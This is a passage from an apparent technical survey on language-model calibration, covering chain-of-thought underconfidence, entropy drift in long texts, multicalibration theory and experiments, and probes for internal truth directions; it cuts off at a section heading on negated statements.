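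They became underconfident because semantic accuracy scores only the most common answer. Suppose that each chain of reasoning has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, and that the mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers. The right answer will then almost always be the most common among 50 samples, so the model's accuracy is close to 100% while its confidence is only 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on the grade-school problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

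In this example, moving all the probability to the most common answer would save up to 0.36 nats per problem, about 16 times as much as the correction from 70% to 60%, so the loss still strongly favors calibration. But the correction is no longer simple, because while writing a flawed chain of reasoning, the model would have to predict that most of its other attempts would have reached a different answer.

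Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well models could learn to predict their own answers. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the grade-school problems. To each model they added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters. They trained the adapter to go straight from a question to the final answers in the model's own 50 samples, whether those were right or wrong. For chain-of-thought, the adapter therefore had to skip the reasoning and guess where it would lead. They then measured the divergence between the adapter's predictions and the model's actual distribution of answers:

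KL gap = the adapter's loss on the model's answers − the entropy of the model's answers over meanings.

Across the five models and three answer styles, a small gap went with a small calibration error. The chain-of-thought cases had large gaps and large errors. So did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences without chain-of-thought, so the pattern isn't simply a difference between reasoning and answering immediately. Still, the test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, one family of models and one dataset.

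### Reasoning does not always worsen calibration

With chain-of-thought, the fine-tuned models were underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the competition problems. In some other studies, reasoning improved the calibration of fine-tuned models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, chain-of-thought cut the calibration error of gpt-4.1-mini from 0.30 to 0.22. The most common answer's average share of the samples barely changed (80% without reasoning and 79% with it), but that answer was correct on 58% of questions instead of 52%.

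This result is compatible with the underconfidence of base models. In both cases, reasoning can make the most common answer more accurate without making the samples agree more. A calibrated model then becomes underconfident, while an overconfident one moves closer to calibration. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

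The explanation also depends on flawed chains of reasoning reaching different wrong answers. If most of them reach the same one, it can win the vote with a large share. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of math problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, and Althoubi did not measure calibration, so the net effect on calibration is unclear. Large majorities can be unreliable even without a prompt to reason. In Ding's data, when at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

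Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the claim that chain-of-thought breaks calibration in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses to science and math questions and concluded that the share of agreeing answers remains well calibrated through long reasoning. They ran this test only on fine-tuned models, because they judged base models unable to follow the task well enough, so it doesn't contradict the finding that base models become underconfident. They also drew only ten samples per prompt, and their main summary was the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if accuracy is half the confidence at every level. Their results are good evidence that agreement is informative after long reasoning, but weaker evidence that an 80% share means an 80% chance of being right.

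### Long texts drift away from the loss

Sampling short answers reveals little about whether a model is calibrated over a text of a thousand tokens. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a property that applies to texts of any length. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its loss:

E[−log p(text written by the model)] = E[−log p(text written by people)].

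The left side measures how uncertain the model is as it writes, and the right side measures how badly it predicts human text. A perfect model would satisfy the equation. The model's text tends to become incoherent when entropy is too high and becomes repetitive when it is too low.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. They gave each model a short opening, had it write up to 1,024 tokens, and compared its entropy at every step with its loss at the same position in the human-written text. The loss stayed level or fell slightly through the text, while the entropy rose well above it and the gap widened as the models wrote.

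Good calibration on individual tokens can't prevent this drift. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from text written by people, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own output, and its small errors lead it into contexts unlike those in its training data. According to earlier theory, the gap can grow with the square root of the number of tokens written. Fewer errors can build up in a short answer, which may be why base models can be calibrated on trivia questions and still drift in long texts.

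Larger models were not much better calibrated on ordinary prose. For the articles and stories, calibration error fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.05. At that rate, halving the error would take about a million times as many parameters. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so halving it would take about ten times as many. Newer model families improved somewhat faster with size than older ones.

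Cao and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the difference between prose and code. They assume a model goes off course whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to r^(−α), the chance of writing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because it keeps adding new rare words. In the code dataset, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. These predictions are close to the measured values, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

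Developers keep long texts coherent by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. In these experiments, lowering the temperature reduced entropy but increased the loss on human text, because the model gave too little probability to some of what people write. Fine-tuned models showed the same tradeoff, and the entropy of the largest ones was too low.

In principle, a model could correct its entropy and lower its loss at the same time. Suppose we raise the probability of every complete text to a power β and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the loss minus the entropy, so if the entropy is too high, a β slightly above 1 lowers the loss. This correction has only one parameter, but computing it is infeasible in practice because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Lowering the temperature one token at a time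 is not equivalent, because it ignores the text that could follow each token.

Cao and colleagues prove that a correction made token by token can achieve the same goal if the model's future entropy is predictable. It adjusts each token's probability as follows:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a) × e^(−aF).

F is the predicted entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses this token, and a is a number fitted at each position to minimize the loss. When a is positive, the correction favors tokens that lead to more predictable text. If F has an average error of at most δ and a is fitted nearly exactly, the corrected model's entropy differs from its loss by at most about 2δ per token. The corrected model's loss is no higher than the original model's.

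As with semantic calibration, the correction requires the model to predict something about its own continuation before writing it. The proof assumes that an algorithm can learn to predict future entropy accurately, which no experiment has yet tested. The procedure is far too slow to use, because it fits a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, and each predictor needs many sampled continuations as training data.

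## Multicalibration: calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within subgroups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% to each of its answers on a test. Half of the questions are about medicine, and it gets 60% of them right. The other half are about law, and it gets 80% of them right. It gets 70% of all the questions right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about law.

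Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a real example. They built a program that estimates the probability that an answer from the language model Qwen3-8B is correct. For 87 answers about computer security, the program gave estimates between 70% and 80%. These estimates averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But in 34 cases the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and only half of the final answers in these cases were correct. Of the other 53 answers, 90.6% were correct. The average estimate was about 76% in both groups.

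A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a standard of fairness. For example, if a hospital offers extra care to patients with a high predicted risk, and its model underestimates the risk for one ethnic group, some patients in that group will miss out on care they need.

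### Groups as auditor functions

The formal definition replaces groups with functions called auditors. An auditor c takes a case x and the model's forecast f(x) and outputs a number between −1 and 1. In Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, a predictor is multicalibrated with error γ for a class of auditors if every auditor in the class satisfies

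|E[c(x, f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

The smooth calibration error uses the same expression, except that the weights here can depend on the case as well as the forecast. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the left side equals the group's share of the data times the size of its bias, where the bias is the average of y − f(x) within the group. An auditor can also select a combination such as "medical questions with forecasts near 70%". In the example of medicine and law, an auditor that outputs 1 for law and −1 for medicine gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, while any auditor that depends only on the forecast gives 0.

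A model is multicalibrated only with respect to a particular class of auditors, and the strength of the property depends on that class. If the auditors depend only on the forecast, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. If the class contains every possible function, only the true probabilities have a multicalibration error of zero. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, such as the cases it gets wrong.

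Multiaccuracy is a weaker property whose auditors depend on the case but not on the forecast. Linear models trained on a proper loss are multiaccurate for the features they use. This generalizes the fact that the average forecast of a logistic regression equals the base rate. Błasiok and colleagues also cite a result that retraining a neural network's last layer with cross-entropy guarantees multiaccuracy for the features in the layer below. Neither result extends to multicalibration.

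### Why one loss seemed too little

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already shown how to make any predictor multicalibrated. Their algorithm searches for an auditor that reveals an error, corrects the forecasts, and repeats until no auditor in the class reveals a large error. Each correction lowers the loss but makes the predictor more complex. This leaves open whether minimizing the loss over a fixed family produces a multicalibrated model. The family may contain another predictor that has a lower loss but is not multicalibrated, just as the best logistic regression can be worse calibrated than a constant forecast.

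Earlier theoretical work showed that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor, meaning that one set of forecasts serves users with many different losses. A farmer and an airline, for example, may use the same rain forecast but lose different amounts from the same mistake. For any convex loss that changes at a limited rate, a user can convert the forecasts into decisions that do about as well as the best model in a benchmark class, including a model chosen for that loss. The benchmark class depends on the auditors. Błasiok and colleagues prove that minimizing a single loss can produce a predictor this versatile if the trained networks are sufficiently larger than the auditors, though they note that one might have expected this to be impossible.

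### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU nodes, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with 0. The auditors are all such networks with k nodes, and the predictors are all those with n nodes. For any α > 0, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every n-node network whose squared loss is within ε of the minimum for its size is multicalibrated with error at most √(α + ε). The guarantee holds even when no n-node network can closely approximate the true probabilities and the minimum loss is high.

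The proof begins by showing that any violation allows a correction that lowers the loss. If some auditor c gives E[c(x, f(x)) (y − f(x))] = β, then replacing the forecast f with f + βc lowers the squared loss by at least β². This follows from expanding the square, as in the proof about the post-processing gap. If a corrected forecast falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearest end of that range lowers the loss further, because it brings the forecast closer to the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. In the example, β is 0.1, and the correction changes the forecasts to 60% for medicine and 80% for law. The squared loss falls from 0.21 to 0.20, which is a drop of exactly β².

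The corrected predictor is only slightly larger than the original. It uses n nodes to compute f, k to compute c from x and f(x), and two to keep the result between 0 and 1 using ReLU(z − ReLU(z − 1)), for a total of n + k + 2. So if f violates multicalibration by β, some network with k + 2 more nodes has a loss at least β² lower.

The remaining difficulty is that this better network is outside the family that the developer searched. Let OPT(n) be the lowest loss that n nodes can achieve. Call a size unlucky if adding k + 2 nodes lowers the minimum by more than α, that is, if

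OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) > α.

At most (k + 2)/α sizes are unlucky, because OPT never rises as n grows and always lies between 0 and 1. For sizes n that leave the same remainder when divided by k + 2, the intervals from n to n + k + 2 do not overlap. The drops in OPT over those intervals therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α of the drops can exceed α. There are k + 2 possible remainders, which gives the bound.

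At any other size, let f be a network within ε of the minimum, and let h be its corrected version. Then

β² ≤ loss(f) − loss(h) ≤ loss(f) − OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ loss(f) − OPT(n) + α ≤ ε + α.

So no auditor with k nodes can find a violation larger than √(α + ε). The only fact about neural networks that the proof uses is that adding a correction to a network gives another, slightly larger network. Logistic regression lacks this property, so it can be miscalibrated even when its loss is minimized.

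### How small a group the theorem covers

Suppose the auditors have 1,000 nodes, α is 0.01 and training reaches the exact minimum. The theorem then excludes at most 1,002/0.01 = 100,200 sizes, and the multicalibration error at every other size is at most 0.1. For a group that holds 5% of the data, this bound holds trivially, because y − f(x) is always between −1 and 1, so the group's contribution cannot exceed 0.05 even if every forecast in it is completely wrong.

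To limit the bias in that group to 0.01, the multicalibration error must be at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. That requires an α of 0.00000025, which excludes up to about 4 billion sizes. The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

| Group's share of the data | Largest bias if α = 0.01 | α needed for a bias of at most 0.01 | Maximum number of excluded sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 10 million |
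| 50% | 0.20 | 0.000025 | 40 million |
| 5% | no limit | 0.00000025 | 4 billion |
| 0.5% | no limit | 0.0000000025 | 401 billion |

Halving a group's share quadruples the number of excluded sizes. The cross-entropy version of the theorem has better constants (about 34,700 excluded sizes for an error of 0.1) but depends on group size in the same way.

Błasiok and colleagues offer two ways to avoid the unlucky sizes. A developer who picks a size at random from a range of 10 million has at most about a 1% chance of picking one of 100,200 unlucky sizes. The developer can instead add a penalty to the loss of α/(k + 2) per node, which might represent the cost of running a larger network. As with the complexity penalty for ordinary calibration, the guarantee then holds without exceptions, and the chosen network has at most (k + 2)/α nodes.

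The number of exceptions may be a weakness of the proof or a real feature of neural networks. To investigate, Błasiok and colleagues applied the same argument to juntas, functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. A junta's size is the number of inputs it uses. For juntas, the argument guarantees multiaccuracy for all but at most k/α sizes.

An example with nine fair coins shows that the exceptions do occur. Let y be 1 if most of the coins land heads and 0 otherwise. A predictor f that uses at most eight coins ignores at least one. Pick an ignored coin, and let the auditor c output 1 if it lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. This coin determines y when the other eight split evenly, so E[cy] is about 0.137. But f doesn't depend on the coin, so E[cf] is 0. Even the best predictor of each size from 0 to 8 therefore violates multiaccuracy by more than 0.1.

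With more coins, and majority votes as auditors, the same construction gives at least k/(6π²α) bad sizes, which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor of about 59. The construction doesn't prove that neural networks have this many bad sizes, but a better upper bound for them would have to use some property other than their ability to absorb corrections.

### The warning against "free fairness"

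Błasiok and colleagues warn twice against reading their theorem as proof that fairness comes free with loss minimization. They assume unlimited data and computing power, and they prove nothing about stochastic gradient descent. They also give no guidance on how large k should be. An auditor can pick out only groups identifiable from the input, which may exclude racial groups if the data doesn't record race. Multicalibration is also just one of several notions of fairness.

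They conclude that if someone finds a group for which a model is miscalibrated, correcting it will lower the loss, so a team trying to minimize the loss has no reason to resist the correction. They advise anyone who wants to protect specific groups to do more than minimize the loss, for instance by collecting more data about those groups or adding informative features.

### Classifiers trained on a single task

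When the theorem appeared, its authors knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. Hansen and colleagues carried out the first broad study of how much explicit correction adds to ordinary training. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the data, using features such as age, sex and race, or words in a text. They then measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

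The table shows results for a dataset on medical visits, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE. "Best algorithm" is the better of the two families of multicalibration algorithms tested. Isotonic regression relabels the forecasts with an increasing function and uses no information about groups.

| Model | Overall error | Worst group | Worst group, best algorithm | Worst group, isotonic regression |
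|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The algorithms did not significantly improve models that were well calibrated overall, but they greatly improved the two poorly calibrated models. Three other tabular datasets gave similar results. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where the algorithms lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks. The algorithms also need their own data, which leaves less for training the model. On the mortgage data, the split that was best for the worst group lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

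These results show that ordinary training is hard to beat, but not that it makes the groups' errors small. The neural network's error on its worst group was more than three times its overall error. Part of that difference is probably noise, because the worst of 10 to 20 measurements on small groups will look bad by chance.

For images and text, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The largest improvement was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model for detecting cancer in images of tissue. The algorithm also reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a small language model that Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. But isotonic regression reduced it more, to 0.032, so much of that model's error within groups was overall miscalibration. On Amazon reviews, the multicalibration algorithm reduced a different network's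 error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.078, because the errors differed between groups.

These networks trained on limited datasets, which is probably one reason for the remaining errors. A network can be nearly multicalibrated on its training examples and much less so on new ones, just as an image classifier can be calibrated on its training images but overconfident on new ones. Hansen and colleagues found signs of this when they reused the training data to run the multicalibration algorithms. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the worst group's error for many models was 0.05 to 0.1 higher with reused data than with fresh data. The study also provides little evidence about pretraining, since its largest language model had 90 million parameters and had been fine-tuned.

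### Hidden regions in base models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested base models directly, without choosing the groups in advance. They used twelve models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Three of their four datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and one of those three is about medicine. In the fourth, the model reads two replies to a request and estimates the probability that a person preferred the first.

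Their method searches for kinds of questions on which a model makes similar errors. It trains a small network to map the model's internal state at the end of each question to a point in a new space. The training favors maps in which neighboring questions have errors in the same direction, so that the errors don't cancel when averaged. A penalty prevents the network from isolating single questions. For each test question, the method averages y − f(x) over nearby training questions. The test question is in the overconfident region if this average is below −0.05 and in the underconfident region if it is above 0.05.

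In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In these 18, the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, the variation between regions grew with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly across subjects.

A search for bad regions will find some by chance, so the whole search was repeated on six combinations with the training labels randomly shuffled. For Ministral-3-14B on the preference data, the gap was 0.117 with real labels and zero with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones, so nearly half of that gap could come from the search itself. The gap was larger with real labels in all six combinations, but the other 42 were not checked this way.

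These findings are consistent with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in base models, because that was an average over each dataset. But they show that the models lack local loss optimality on these questions. Correcting the model's confidence with the estimated local errors reduced calibration error on held-out questions in both kinds of region. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which use only the confidence, reduced it less reliably.

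### Calibration across languages

Groups defined by language are among the easiest for an auditor to identify. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human-translated multiple-choice questions. The table shows the ECE for four of these families on a test in 15 languages.

| Model family | English | Average of other languages |
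|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

Calibration was better in English for every family except Olmo3, which was poorly calibrated in all languages. Qwen3's small gap between English and other languages may reflect its training data, which covered 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. On a test in 122 languages, LLaMA3 had lower squared loss in languages with more text on the web. This is only weak evidence about calibration, because a model also gets a lower squared loss by knowing more answers. Low accuracy doesn't always mean poor calibration. In Yoruba, LLaMA3's accuracy was 27.4%, barely better than guessing among four options, but its ECE was only 8.2%.

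Zhou and colleagues also computed each model's confidence from its intermediate layers. In English, calibration improved all the way to the final layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then worsened. So the models already had the information needed for better confidence, but the final layers didn't use it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that English-focused fine-tuning is partly responsible, so the language gap may not come from pretraining alone.

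### Why the theorem and the evidence can both hold

The theorem limits each group's bias multiplied by its share of the training data, and that share is tiny for most groups in these experiments. Suppose one token in a million in the pretraining text answers a medical question, and the model gives these answers a 70% probability when 60% are right. Correcting this would save 0.023 nats on each such answer, but only about 0.00000002 nats per token of training text. Limiting the bias in such a group to 0.1 with 1,000-node auditors would require an α of 10⁻¹⁴, and the theorem could then exclude 10¹⁷ network sizes. This would explain why calibration can be poor in languages with little text, even though a very small program can recognize the language.

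The test questions also differ from the training text. The theorem applies to new cases drawn from the same source as the training data, but few web documents involve judging which of two replies is more helpful. Even a perfect model of web text could be miscalibrated about which reply a company's annotators prefer.

The more plausible explanation is that pretraining provided almost no incentive to make these corrections. The corrections are less likely to have been too complex for the models to learn. The network that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained had only two hidden layers of 512 nodes, and its input was a state that the language model had already computed. The comparison with stored training questions adds more computation, but little compared with that of a model with billions of parameters.

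The tabular experiments come closest to the theorem's assumptions. The networks were trained and tested on the same task, and the groups depended on input features and each contained at least 0.5% of the data. Explicit multicalibration also usually added least in these experiments. Overall, the evidence suggests that training on a proper loss gives good calibration within groups that are large in the training data and easy to recognize, but much weaker assurance about rare groups.

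### Multicalibrating on purpose

Developers who need calibration within particular groups can correct a model after training. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Earlier algorithms required a list of groups, such as "adults in the United States". MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the miscalibrated combinations itself.

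MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the previous ones. The trees take the features and the original model's forecast as input, so they can find errors that occur only for some users and at some confidence levels. Correcting the forecasts can create new errors at the new confidence levels, so MCGrad repeats the procedure with the corrected forecasts as input until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

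Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, a simple rescaling of the forecasts, in live tests of 27 models. MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of them. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it lowered cross-entropy for 88.7% and ECE for 86%. The median reduction was 1.4% for cross-entropy and 54% for ECE. So the loss of most of these production models could still be reduced. The gains may not come from calibration alone, because trees that use the features can also learn patterns that the original model missed. MCGrad also made 76.7% of the models better at separating positive cases from negative ones.

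Researchers have started to apply the same idea to language models' answers. Fedorova and colleagues start with a rough estimate of how likely each answer from Qwen3-8B is to be correct. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level where a correction would lower the squared loss most, and replaces the estimate there with the observed frequency of correct answers. They compare groups based on the question's topic with groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

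On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the squared loss was 0.137 after calibration without groups, 0.127 with topic groups, and 0.112 with both topic and reasoning groups. Across four benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the loss by 4.5% to 15.0%. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm had no information about topics. This suggests that signs of doubt in the model's reasoning reveal similar errors across many subjects. But the method needs questions with known answers from the domain where people will use it, and the corrections worked best on the benchmark they were learned from.

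## Internal features that track truth

Calibration is a property of a model's outputs, but researchers have also looked for free properties inside models, especially internal activity that differs between true and false statements. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in that space that separates true statements from false ones. To find one, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from the activations.

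A model may represent whether a statement is true, use that representation to compute its output, and say what is true, but none of these guarantees the next. Minimizing the loss encourages a model to represent truth if that helps it predict later text, but doesn't encourage it to favor true statements. In a document full of errors, a model that uses its knowledge of truth to lower the loss will predict further errors.

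### Why one falsehood helps to predict the next

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise version of this argument. Writers who get one fact wrong are more likely to get others wrong. After the sentence "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax", for example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better. The same logic applies to British and American spelling, but here the hidden variable is the reliability of the source.

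To work out how much this reduces the loss, Ravfogel and colleagues imagine documents that each make two claims, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. In a share ρ of the documents, both claims are true. In the rest, the writer picks both answers at random from a long list of A possibilities. Suppose a model has memorized all the facts and has to predict the second answer.

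If the model uses the first fact to tell which kind of document it is reading, it can give the right answer a probability of 1 in a true document and give every answer 1/A in a false one. If it ignores the first fact, it must make the same forecast in both kinds of document: about ρ for the right answer and (1 − ρ)/A for each wrong one. This adds log(1/ρ) to its loss in a true document and, when A is large, about log(1/(1 − ρ)) in a false one. On average, recognizing the kind of document saves

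ρ log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log(1/(1 − ρ)).

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. In base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

| Share of true documents | Saving (bits) | Saving (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.008 |

Even when 99% of documents are true, the reduction in loss on the second fact is more than twice the 0.023 nats that a model gains by correcting its confidence from 70% to 60%. But these figures are for a corpus in which every document is either entirely right or entirely random.

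Real text mixes true and false statements much more than the artificial documents do. Ravfogel and colleagues checked 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each event by whether it happened. Among the events with a definite label, 2.1% were false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. So after one false event, the probability that another event in the article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. At these rates, knowing whether one earlier event is false reduces the loss from predicting whether the next is false by only about 0.0002 nats, compared with 0.10 nats if false events clustered perfectly. A model can combine evidence from many events, but the incentive to track truth is still far weaker than in the artificial documents.

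The check also might not be measuring false claims. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not happen may count as containing a false event, and the numbers would then partly reflect the clustering of denials. Errors probably cluster more strongly on the web as a whole, which contains both encyclopedias and conspiracy sites, but the news articles are not evidence of this.

### How a one-layer model detects a false statement

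Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a very small transformer on the artificial documents to see how a network might compute a truth signal. It has a single layer, whose main part is a matrix that works as a memory. When the model reads a subject, the matrix adds the answer that goes with it and subtracts the subject. When the model reads an answer, the matrix adds the subject that goes with it and subtracts the answer. For the statement "The capital of France is Rome", the sum is

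− capital of France + capital of Italy + Paris − Rome.

If the statement is true, the matrix adds and subtracts the same subject and the same answer, so all four terms cancel. If the statement is false, all four remain and make the vector longer.

The model then applies layer normalization, a standard step in language models, which here divides the vector by its length. Suppose the vector also contains two entries of size 1, one for the current token and one for its position, and each of the four leftover terms has size 1/2. The length is then √2 for a true statement and √3 for a false one. After normalization, the position entry is 0.71 for a true statement and 0.58 for a false one, so a linear probe can separate the two. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction sharper after a true statement and flatter after a false one, which lowers the loss.

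In this model, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones before normalization. Take two true statements and swap their answers to get two false ones. Each statement's vector at that stage is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the answer, so the two true vectors have the same total as the two false ones. A linear score therefore can't be high for both true statements and low for both false ones.

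### Memorization comes before truth

The mechanism compares a statement with facts the model has memorized, so memorization has to come first. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on documents that were 99% true, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the right answer even in false documents. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples), and at about the same time the model's predictions in false documents became less confident. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two phases.

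The signal appeared later when 99.9% of the documents were true and did not appear when all of them were, as one would expect if the model learns the signal because it lowers the loss. However, in a simpler version of the model that could not learn where to attend, the signal appeared even without false documents, as a side effect of how the memory formed. An incentive to detect falsehood is therefore not always necessary for the signal to appear.

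The table shows how the two abilities developed in Pythia-6.9B, a real language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The probe predicts whether the preceding sentences were true. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
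|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memory and the truth signal developed together instead of in two clear phases, perhaps because training kept introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in this model, where it built up gradually over many layers. The one-layer model thus demonstrates that prediction can produce a truth direction, but it probably doesn't describe how large models produce one.

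### False context lowers a model's confidence in the truth

A model that tracks the reliability of its source should become less likely to give a correct answer after reading false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with sentences about which languages people speak. The correct word was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear probe on the model's activations still separated true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers.

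The drop alone does not show that the model represents truth, because a few wrong examples in a prompt might teach it to continue with wrong languages. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences and added a multiple of it to one layer's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences, so the direction has some influence on the output.

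An earlier explanation by Nitish Joshi and colleagues relies on personas, the kinds of writers that a model learns to imitate. As Ravfogel and colleagues describe it, some personas are more truthful than others, and a model can identify them by style, such as the formal prose of Wikipedia or the casual tone of social media. Both explanations assume that reliability varies between sources, but they differ in how the model estimates it. A model that uses style doesn't need to have learned the facts, but it can misclassify a falsehood in encyclopedic prose as true. Comparing statements with memory can detect that falsehood, but only if the model has learned the relevant fact.

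Pretraining probably rewards both methods, since real text contains both kinds of evidence. The artificial documents contain no differences in style, so the one-layer model must have used its memory. Style is also an unlikely explanation for many probe results, because researchers often put true and false statements in the same form, such as "The city of Paris is in France."

### The search for a truth direction

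Researchers reported truth directions well before they had this explanation. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues recovered answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's activations without labels, by comparing pairs of contrasting statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell then used labeled examples to train a small neural network to recognize true statements. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe was enough and that a direction found on one topic often worked on others. These results raised hopes for a lie detector that could read the truth from a model's activations, whatever the model said.

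The separation that probes find between true and false statements is a result of training. To test whether the probes were creating it themselves, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy with random parameters. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random one.

The other objection is that a statement's wording might reveal whether it is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers that saw only short runs of characters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. On most of the datasets, they did little better than chance. On two datasets about which number is larger, they were right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success there is almost no evidence about the model. But when Garg trained the classifiers on those two datasets and tested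 them on Spanish–English translations, their accuracy fell to 49%, so wording cannot explain how Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97% on the same transfer.

### Why probes fail on negated statements

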